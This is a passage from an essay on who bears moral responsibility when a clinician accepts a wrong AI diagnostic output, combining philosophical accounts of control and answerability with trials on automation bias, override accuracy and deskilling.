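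The mechanism must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must believe, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions have effects and that others may judge them morally for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows what kind of method they have chosen, so they can't shift blame for the result to the coin.

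A radiologist who signs whatever the tool suggests is a bit like the coin tosser, though the tool is much more reliable than a coin. The radiologist chose this method, and others may fairly hold them responsible for that choice. Whether it was a bad choice depends on what they knew about the tool and how much time they had.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is awkward for the override argument because it allows a person to be responsible even if they could not have brought about a different result. Suppose that, because of a bug, the hospital's system would have blocked any report that contradicted a low score that night, and the radiologist had no other way to raise the alarm. A careless radiologist who glances at the score and signs, without discovering the bug, has no power to override but seems just as blameworthy as a careless colleague on a working system. So if Fischer and Ravizza are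 right, the power to override is not what makes a radiologist responsible, and how they reached the decision matters more.

The radiologist who missed the borderline bleed has guidance control. They read the images with care, would have reported an obvious bleed whatever the score, and knew the report was theirs. That makes them a possible target of blame but doesn't show that they did anything wrong. A radiologist can decide carefully, in a way that responds to most of the relevant reasons, and still miss one that is very hard to see.

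### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to people who act through machines. They wrote about meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons that won wide support before anyone had worked it out in detail. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for such control. The human may be unable to influence the part of the process that matters most, may have too little information (as when the job is just to press a button whenever a light goes on), or may be unable to judge what the system can really do.

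They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system, including the people who operate it, demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment lie between the human and the result. The system also has to respond to the facts, since it can't serve anyone's reasons if it gets the facts wrong. They adapt a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks whether the output would have been different if the facts had been different. One image classifier seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies very well, but it was detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a bleed detector might score well in tests without tracking bleeds at all if, say, most of the bleeds in its training data came from one model of scanner.

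The relevant reasons can belong to designers, managers or legislators instead of the radiologist, and they need not be good. A hospital that made its tool less sensitive to reduce alerts might have excellent control over it even though patients suffered.

Override authority can greatly improve tracking. If the radiologist catches some of what the tool misses, the two together respond better to the patient's interests than the tool would alone. This depends on whether clinicians can tell when the AI is wrong.

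Tracing concerns human understanding. There must be at least one person involved in designing or using the system who meets both parts of the condition:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of how the system affects the world.

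The same person has to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders will take care of how the army uses it. The commanders accept that its use is their decision, but they overestimate what it can do. The two groups together have all the necessary understanding, but no one person does, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

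The same thing could happen in a hospital. The developer's engineers know that the tool does badly on small bleeds near the base of the skull, and assume that a radiologist will catch them. The radiologist knows that they are responsible for the report, but has never heard about this weakness. Giving the radiologist a right to override, or a law that protects them when they use it, makes it even clearer that others will hold them to account, but they still don't know what the tool misses. On this account, an override right might therefore secure only the half of what tracing requires that exposes the radiologist to blame.

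A final human decision is not strictly necessary for control either. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, though they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough to do without that decision. In principle, a commander who knows what a weapon can do and chooses carefully where to use it could be in control without approving every attack. By the same reasoning, the person who tested a hospital's AI tool and decided which patients it was suitable for might have more control over what happens to those patients than a radiologist signing the fiftieth report of the night.

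### When the trail leads back to the hospital

Blame for a decision can trace back to an earlier failure by the person who made it, as when a radiologist skipped the training session. It can also trace back to someone else, which matters when the person who made the decision has a good excuse.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to pilots, whose position is much like a radiologist's. Modern aircraft have systems that steer them to avoid collisions. The usual policy is to defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but the pilot can override it, for example when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. Van den Hoven argues that the pilot's responsibility starts well before the emergency. Pilots should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone check for them. A pilot who could have checked but didn't, and is later locked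 into a system that won't let them avoid a crash, may be responsible because of that earlier failure.

No pilot can inspect everything, though, so pilots rely on engineers, mechanics, inspectors and administrators. If the pilot did nothing wrong but one of these people failed to do their job, the person who failed may be responsible.

For a radiologist, the equivalent of the pilot's check would be to attend the training, find out what the tool tends to miss, and complain if the rota leaves no time to look at the images. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make such checks impossible or needlessly hard. A radiologist who did none of this may deserve some blame even for missing the borderline bleed. If they did all of it, responsibility could lie with the hospital instead. The hospital may have relied on test results from elsewhere and never tried the tool on its own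 patients, many of whom have had brain surgery. It may have shortened the time for each scan on the assumption that radiologists would now need only a glance. Or other radiologists may have reported misses of this kind and nobody passed the warning on.

In each of these cases the radiologist had the power to reject the score but lacked the information or time that would have given them a reason to do so. Somebody at the hospital was in a position to provide what was missing. But if the hospital tested the tool, trained its staff and gave them time to read, an investigator may find that everyone involved did their job properly and nobody is to blame.

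### What comes with the role

Doctors also differ from ordinary users of software because they have publicly committed to using specialised knowledge for the patient's good. The medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino called this commitment the "act of profession". He thought that clinical judgement has to answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), by Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, builds on his work. Omeljančiuk and colleagues think that AI can help with the first two questions, but that the third needs a person who can take the patient's values and circumstances into account.

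This fits choosing a treatment better than reading the head scan, where the radiologist mostly has to say what is wrong. But the commitment applies to both. A radiologist took on the duty to look for bleeds by becoming a radiologist, and buying a tool doesn't cancel it.

It is less clear that the commitment makes the radiologist blameworthy for trusting the tool. Omeljančiuk and colleagues themselves say that if a tool has been shown to reduce errors in a task, refusing to use it without justification would be a failure of professional responsibility. So the duty can be a reason for trusting the AI as well as a reason against it. The radiologist promised to use skill and care on the patient's behalf, and they can keep that promise and still clear a scan that shows a bleed.

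Kiener argues that the radiologist in that case still owes the family an answer, despite not being at fault. He calls this strict moral answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. Williams's blameless lorry driver meets both conditions. He may have little more to say than that he took every care and it happened anyway, but he owes the child's parents that much. If he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. The radiologist also meets both conditions, since their report helped to cause the death and guarding against missed bleeds is their job.

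This is a minority view. The philosopher David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and so thinks the lorry driver is not answerable for the accident. The disagreement probably matters less for the radiologist, because clearing a scan, unlike hitting the child, plainly expresses a judgement. Even someone who thinks the driver is not answerable could ask the radiologist for reasons.

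Could a radiologist also take on the blame simply by agreeing to it? Mishra's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, mentions a similar proposal from military ethics as deserving further thought. A person of high enough standing would accept "blank check" responsibility for what a machine does, even without having caused it. In his 2025 book, Kiener argues that people can make themselves responsible by an act of will, much as they bind themselves by making a promise. But he limits this power to answerability, because whether someone deserves blame depends on whether they were at fault, not on whether they agreed to accept it. He also limits it to people who had some part in developing or using the system, because a stranger who claimed responsibility would have nothing to offer the victims and might even insult them.

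This matters for any hospital policy that says clinicians take full responsibility for the AI outputs they accept. Such a policy can require the radiologist to meet the family and explain what happened, and it might also affect who pays. But it can't make the radiologist careless if they read the scan carefully.

### The AI as a colleague

Doctors often ask one another for second opinions, and people rarely speak of a responsibility gap when the colleague is wrong. The doctor in charge weighs the opinion and decides. If an AI's output is just one more opinion, perhaps it creates no responsibility gap either.

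In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) develop this comparison into a rule. The doctor makes a diagnosis, and the AI then gives its own. If the two agree, the doctor can go ahead. If they disagree, the doctor should consult another physician, because the doctor then has more to justify, whichever view they take.

The rule improves on a bare right to override. A radiologist who wants to dismiss a high score has to ask a colleague first, and the colleague may spot the bleed. But the rule doesn't help with the borderline case, where the radiologist saw nothing definite and the score was low. Because the two agreed, the radiologist carries on under the rule. This kind of error does not appear to be rare. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate from work by Rosenbacke and colleagues that "false confirmation", in which a clinician uncritically accepts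 an AI's agreement with their own mistake, occurs in 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, reply to Kempt and Nagel that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so a doctor who agrees with the AI has as much to justify as one who disagrees. If they are right, that helps the override argument, which depends on treating acceptance as a real decision. But a doctor can meet this burden. "I looked carefully, and the tool has a good record on scans like this one" justifies accepting the AI's reading, even if the patient turns out to have been bleeding.

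The order in which doctor and AI give their opinions also matters. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, expect that some doctors will want to see the machine's diagnosis first and then fit their own to it. They suggest tools that respond only after the doctor has made a diagnosis, along with an appeal to doctors' professional ethics. The brain-bleed tool at Singapore General Hospital instead processes the scan and sends its alerts before the neuroradiologist's review. The neuroradiologist presumably treats the absence of an alert as an opinion too.

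Software also differs from a colleague in two ways that bear on blame. The first is that a colleague can explain their judgment. Mishra describes a doctor who worries that a brain scan shows a stroke and consults a colleague, who thinks the risk is low. The colleague can point to the features in question and say why they are inconclusive, and the doctor can judge whether that makes sense. A deep-learning model may provide no such explanation. Mishra thinks other information could replace it, such as the model's confidence in this result, its record on similar cases, and how it compares with doctors of different seniority. If studies showed that patients did at least as well when doctors relied on such figures, the profession could build a standard of care around them.

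That seems reasonable, but doctors would have to make new kinds of judgments about how accurate the model is for this type of patient, how accurate they are themselves, and how far to move towards the model's view when they disagree with it. Mishra points out that these questions may be well outside what doctors normally have the skill to evaluate, which could make them less blameworthy for getting the answers wrong. A doctor might also follow the best possible standard exactly and the patient could still die. Mishra accepts that some responsibility gaps would remain in such cases, but thinks it would be backwards to close them by returning to methods that are worse for patients.

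The other difference is that a colleague can share the blame. Suppose a human specialist had carelessly told the radiologist that the borderline scan was clear. Most of the blame would fall on the specialist, and a radiologist who reasonably trusted a good specialist would deserve little or none. If the same advice had come from software, the radiologist would have acted no worse, so it is hard to see why they should inherit the specialist's share. If anything, the comparison with a colleague counts against blaming the radiologist.

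### When trusting the tool becomes careless

The override argument therefore needs an account of when a clinician should have seen a reason to reject the AI's output. Verdicchio and Perin (2022) offer one in *When Doctors and AI Interact*. In their case, which is much like the head scan, a doctor uses an imaging system that fails to flag cancerous tissue, and the doctor misses the cancer too.

Verdicchio and Perin argue that because only humans can be responsible, humans must keep meaningful control over these systems, which gives them duties of due diligence. Designers, manufacturers, distributors and users each have their own duties to assess the risks and keep the system under control. To work out how much checking this leaves for the doctor, Verdicchio and Perin use a rule from legal theory called the principle of confidence. People who take part in a shared activity, such as driving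 or surgery, may assume that the others are taking due care, and need not check on them constantly. A driver with a green light can assume that the cross traffic will stop, but has to brake if they see a lorry speeding towards the junction.

In the same way, a doctor may normally trust a tool that its makers have tested and certified. Once there are evident and concrete signs of error, the doctor has a duty to contradict the tool and may be at fault for following it. Such signs could include outputs very different from what the doctor has come to expect. The doctor also loses the right to rely on the tool for uses outside its authorisation, or when there are already serious doubts about its reliability.

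This supplies the step missing from the override argument. A doctor who can reject an output has a duty to do so when there is a sign of a problem that the doctor could have noticed. Without such a sign, the doctor can normally trust the tool and is normally not to blame. Verdicchio and Perin count this as an advantage, because clinicians would not have to prove their innocence whenever a tool failed. They still say that the doctor always takes moral responsibility for the final decision, though not always legal responsibility. For the radiologist with the borderline bleed, this moral responsibility makes most sense as answerability, since by their principle the radiologist may have done nothing wrong.

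Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge three problems. It may be too early to say that AI systems are normally reliable. Noticing a sign of error usually means checking the result, which is the work that trust was supposed to save. And the principle was made for people who owe one another duties, while an AI has no duties. This last problem seems the easiest to deal with, since the doctor can be said to trust the people behind the tool.

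There can be a great many of those people. Verdicchio and Perin take the example of software that looks for malformations in the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They list six ways in which the diagnosis could be missed:

- The MRI scanner malfunctions.
- The software that cleans up the image malfunctions.
- The malformation disappears when the software rescales the image to match a standard brain.
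- The researchers' model of the corpus callosum leaves out the feature that is abnormal.
- The program that classifies the image malfunctions.
- The clinician wrongly rejects a correct result.

A neural network may also fail because its developers chose poor settings or trained it on images that did not include the relevant pattern. Of all the failures listed, only a bad override is the clinician's mistake. Few of the others would leave a sign that a clinician could notice. A badly distorted image might, but a gap in the training data probably would not.

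Verdicchio and Perin make a large exception to the principle of confidence, however. They think that trusting an opaque machine-learning system would be imprudent, and suggest that the doctor should make the diagnosis independently, even when nothing looks wrong. This exception covers much modern imaging software. It also brings back the dilemma Habli and colleagues described, in which a doctor who works everything out independently gains little from the software.

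Under this stricter rule, the radiologist was wrong to give any weight to the low score. But it isn't obvious that they are to blame for the death, because they were unsure about the images and might have cleared the scan even without the AI's score.

### Somebody to ask

The override argument is much stronger if it concludes only that the radiologist has to answer for the decision. If the radiologist had no authority to reject the score, the family could reasonably ask what the score was, but not why the radiologist accepted it. Authority over the report makes the second question fair, even if the radiologist turns out to have a complete excuse.

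This helps patients in practice, because they can question a known person who has medical training and works in the same building, instead of having to track down an engineer at a software company. Verdicchio and Perin connect this with consent, since patients have a right to an explanation of their treatment and a doctor who follows a tool blindly cannot give one. Omeljančiuk and colleagues stress what override authority does for doctors. They want clinical judgement to come first, with no forced automation, and clinicians to keep the authority to act on that judgement. They also want clinicians to be open with patients about the use of AI, and its outputs to be traceable and explainable.

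The radiologist who read the scan with the borderline bleed could tell the family, "I looked at the images twice and saw nothing I was sure of. The tool gave a low score, and it had been right for months, so I reported the scan as clear." That is a real answer, and the family can check parts of it by asking how long the radiologist spent on the scan and what the tool's record was.

The family will probably also ask why the tool missed the bleed, and the radiologist is unlikely to know. The hospital might know whether the tool has missed similar bleeds, and the developer might know whether the training data included them. If Kiener is right, the hospital and the developer also owe the family answers. But a family that has one doctor to question may never think to ask anyone else, and the doctor may then take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Someone has to press the developer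 for an explanation, and a radiologist on the night shift probably can't make the company give one.

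## Whether clinicians can tell when the AI is wrong

A radiologist who accepts a wrong score deserves blame only if a careful reader could have seen that something was wrong. The argument from override authority therefore depends partly on how often clinicians notice the AI's errors. A clinician who overrode a good tool at random would mostly reject correct outputs, because most of its outputs are correct. So the power to override is useful only to the extent that clinicians can tell which outputs are wrong.

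### When overriding helps

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, three numbers determine how well a clinician and an AI do together. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *h* the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. Then:

accuracy together = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

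The first part is the correct outputs that the clinician leaves alone, and the second is the errors that the clinician puts right.

Suppose the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and the clinician corrects 60 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct outputs. The numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly discerning clinician, who is twelve times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. Over 1,000 cases, the four outcomes come out like this on average:

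| Outcome | Cases | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Followed and the AI was right | 902.5 | Right |
| Followed and the AI was wrong | 20 | Wrong |
| Overrode and the AI was wrong | 30 | Right |
| Overrode and the AI was right | 47.5 | Wrong |

Together, the clinician and the AI get 932.5 of the 1,000 cases right, whereas the AI alone would have got 950. The clinician is good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but the AI produces so many more correct outputs (950) than errors (50) that about six in ten overrides reject a correct output.

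Overriding breaks even when the clinician corrects as many errors as they introduce, which happens when *f* = *h*(1 − *a*)/*a*. Here that is about 3.2 per cent. If the clinician still caught 60 per cent of the AI's errors, the break-even *f* would be 0.6 per cent for an AI that was right 99 per cent of the time and 15 per cent for one that was right 80 per cent of the time. So a clinician whose *h* and *f* stayed the same might help patients by overriding one version of a tool and harm them by overriding a more accurate version.

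The clinician in the example still accepts 20 wrong outputs and can be blamed for each, because they could have overridden it. Overriding more often would reduce that number, but unless their judgement also improved, they would change more correct outputs to wrong ones. A more reluctant clinician, who overrides only on strong evidence, might catch 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly change 0.5 per cent of the correct outputs. With the AI, this clinician would get about 960 cases right, more than the AI alone, but would accept 35 wrong outputs instead of 20. Judging the two clinicians by the AI errors they accept would therefore favour the first, even though patients would do better with the second.

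The formula gives a missed bleed, which can kill the patient, the same weight as a false alarm, which may lead only to a second look. A clinician who lowers overall accuracy might still save lives if they mostly catch bleeds the AI missed and their own errors are mostly false alarms. When a diagnosis has many possible answers, a clinician can reject a wrong one without finding the right one, so *h* has to count only the errors the clinician corrects.

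### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, traces the idea to research on aviation and reviews the medical evidence. In an earlier mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a tool in clinical use would have, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias but not how often it affects them in a clinic.

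Another study that Sánchez reviews is closer to the head scan with the low score. Ten breast-screening readers in the British health service looked at cancers that an AI had failed to mark. They had found a median of 71 per cent of these cancers when working alone, but found only 39 per cent with the AI. An unmarked image apparently reassured them, although the study was small and its organisers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

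More recent trials use language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report a trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

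Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so if the errors account for the whole difference, doctors lost roughly 28 points on the cases that contained them. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

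Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a language model's own mistakes. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering a question, the doctor saw the answer from a system called CORA, with the guideline and textbook passages it cited, and could then change their own answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. As Chanda and colleagues point out, the doctors were far from blindly obedient, but they gave up correct answers much too often for their oversight to be called reliable.

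The problem may have less to do with machines than the term "automation bias" suggests. In another experiment Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but said it came from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally. If doctors are no worse at catching a machine's mistakes than a colleague's, it is hard to see why anyone should blame them more for missing the machine's.

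Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with medical consultations. The researchers tested whether they could tell from the doctors' notes alone which consultations had used it. They did little better than chance, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They took this as evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. The result is reassuring about copying, but doctors who ignored the chatbot entirely would have produced it too, and the test did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

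This makes the knowledge condition harder to apply. The radiologists in the mammography experiment could have rated most of those images correctly without help, so they were capable of spotting the errors. Verdicchio and Perin's principle would therefore seem to put them at fault. Yet when most members of a profession fail in the same way, it is odd to call each failure careless. It might be fairer to ask how many competent clinicians would have caught the same wrong output under the same conditions. A clinician who misses an error that nine in ten would catch should have to explain why, but if only one in ten would catch it, the fault probably lies with whoever relied on clinicians to do so. A hospital could estimate this proportion by putting a few known errors into practice cases, which would give it evidence at least as good as most people in a dispute about blame would have.

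### Doctors alone, AI alone, and both together

The formula counts both wrong advice that clinicians accept and correct advice that they reject. In recent trials, rejecting correct advice has been at least as serious a problem as accepting wrong advice.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. The doctors listed up to three diagnoses, and those in the AI group could revise their list after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. In 178 instances the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor ended up with the right diagnosis in 85 of these but not in the other 93, despite having seen it among GPT-5's suggestions.

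Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. This is weak evidence of how doctors handle wrong suggestions, because the 69 appear to include every answer that was right at the outset, whatever GPT-5 had suggested. Most of those doctors presumably saw advice that agreed with them.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They customised GPT-4 to assess a case itself, compare its assessment with the doctor's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy American doctors used it, some seeing the AI's opinion first and others giving their own first. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 50 doctors simply had access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources.

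| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, reasoning score | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, right answer | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

In three of the four trials, AI clearly helped the doctors. In none of them did the doctors help the AI, although in Everett and colleagues' trial the difference between the pair and the AI alone was small enough to be chance. (Their paper gives the AI's own score as 90 per cent in the summary and 87 per cent in the results.)

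The last figure in the table and rough values for *h* and *f* can be calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues publish. The doctors ended up right on about 34 per cent of CORA's errors (*h*) and wrong on about 10 per cent of its correct answers (*f*). At that value of *h*, they would have had to keep *f* below about 5 per cent to correct more errors than they introduced. CORA had been right in 67 of the 128 cases where their final answer was wrong, so a hospital that looked only for doctors following bad advice would have missed more than half of the errors.

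The same thing has happened in radiology. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar calls this automation neglect.

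These results fit a broader pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners. But when the human was better than the AI, the two together outperformed the human alone, and when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a separate meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which teams outperformed both partners less often than the researchers had expected.

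The trials in the table weaken the assumption that a human check makes an AI safer. When the tool is more accurate than the person checking it, the check is useful only if it is selective. The trials don't show that hospitals should let the software decide, because most of them used tidy written cases and the doctors had no patient to examine.

### Explanations, citations and training

Showing doctors the AI's reasons might help them see when those reasons are bad, but whether it does seems to depend on the kind of reasons they get.

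Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked without AI. The rest saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis alone, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step group was significantly more accurate than the control group, by about 12 percentage points.

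Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists catch errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses give this only limited support. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30 per cent of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, 25 to 31 per cent when they saw a bare diagnosis, and 63 to 80 per cent when they saw a list of five diagnoses. The reasoning therefore helped radiologists reject errors much more than the list did, but no more than a bare diagnosis. Some of the step-by-step group's advantage may also have come from GPT-4's higher accuracy when it reasoned in steps (80 per cent, against 75 for the bare diagnosis). The advantage remained in one analysis that adjusted for this, but disappeared in another that included only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

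Other kinds of explanation have done little to protect clinicians from AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became less accurate when given advice from a systematically biased AI. Showing them which parts of an image had influenced the AI did not prevent this.

Citations can make the AI's errors harder to catch. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When they started out right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support a wrong answer, though no passage really could. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so perhaps the questions with convincing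 citations were harder. Still, a doctor who reads the sources has done roughly what hospitals ask of a careful user, and it would be strange to call that doctor careless when a source turns out to be misleading.

The evidence on training is more limited than it looks. All the doctors in Qazi's 2025 trial had taken the 20-hour course, and wrong advice still misled them. But as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course might have helped a good deal without solving the problem. Bentegeac and colleagues report that in a separate trial of 60 trained doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent and those without it 42.6 per cent. Trained doctors can evidently do much better or much worse with AI advice, depending on whether it is right.

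Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again inserted serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of about 1 to 14 points.

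The rating was the average from three other language models. So the doctors got better at spotting one AI's mistakes partly because they were shown ratings from other AIs. That may be very good for patients, but it makes it harder to say that the doctor's own judgement is the safeguard. If all four models make the same mistake and the rating is green, the doctor has an even better excuse for going along with it.

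Sometimes clinicians can't tell that the AI is wrong, however closely they examine the case. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes the later evaluation, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors and nurses see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily work out such rates. A clinician who was reassured by the absence of an alert may have been wrong to be, but it was the people who chose and maintained the model who were able to find that out.

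### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians' ability to correct the AI may also decline as they use it. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that points out possible polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

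The study covered 1,443 procedures and measured something that matters to patients. But it was a before-and-after comparison over a short period, so the drop could be due to a change in the kind of patients or in something else at the clinics. The study also doesn't show whether the endoscopists had lost a skill or had just become less attentive when the AI was off, which might be easier to reverse.

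Patients probably did better with the AI on. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, this kind of software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for that gain, provided the software is always available and usually right. The lost skill matters in the cases where the software is unavailable or wrong. In the formula, *a* goes up and *h* goes down, while the clinician's right to override does not change.

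Newer doctors may never learn to tell when the AI is wrong. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who rely on language models for answers could fail to learn how to generate and revise diagnoses themselves. The warning rests largely on opinion pieces and surveys, so it is more a reasonable fear than a finding. If it proves right, blame will be harder to trace. A doctor who trained in a hospital where everyone used the AI, and who was never asked to read a scan without it, is much less at fault for what they don't know than one who skipped the training session.

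### Does being responsible make doctors more careful?

One defence of blaming clinicians for errors is that those who know they will be blamed might read the scan more closely before signing. Liu and Wu (2026) tested something close to this idea in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*.

The study began with 105 licensed doctors in China, who were recruited through an online platform and randomly assigned to four groups. Excluding nine who failed attention checks left 96, with 24 in each group. Each doctor worked through ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. Doctors could revise their answer only if the two diagnoses differed.

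The researchers told one group of doctors that they had full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about accountability when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group received none of these interventions.

| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
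| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. Doctors in the dynamic group got about seven in ten cases right, compared with six in ten in the control group, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (P = 0.004). Doctors in the equal-responsibility group were less accurate than the control group, but that result was not conclusive (P = 0.07). They were clearly worse at matching their confidence to their performance. Liu and Wu suggest that these doctors may have felt less personally responsible and left some of the thinking to the AI, but the trial did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

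The result for full responsibility is the most relevant to override rights. Telling doctors they were responsible had no detectable effect in this trial, but that does not show that the threat of blame has no effect. With 24 doctors in each group, the data are compatible with full responsibility lowering accuracy by nine percentage points or raising it by nearly ten. The control group may also have assumed that they were responsible, as doctors usually do, in which case the other group learned nothing new from the statement. The doctors also faced no real liability, and a sentence on a screen in an online study is a weak substitute for the prospect of a lawsuit or a patient's death.

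It is also unclear why the reminders worked. Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than doctors in the other two groups, but the final accuracy of these two groups differed by 22 points. That suggests the reminders made doctors more selective about which advice to take, as the formula requires. But Liu and Wu report only overall accuracy, not accuracy for right and wrong advice separately, so the doctors might have become better at accepting correct diagnoses without becoming better at rejecting wrong ones.

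The small gap between confidence and accuracy in the dynamic group also does not settle whether doctors can tell when the AI is wrong. These doctors were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so a gap of only 0.04 presumably compares each doctor's average confidence with their overall share of right answers. Doctors can know roughly how often they are wrong without knowing which cases they got wrong, and they need to know which cases to decide when to override.

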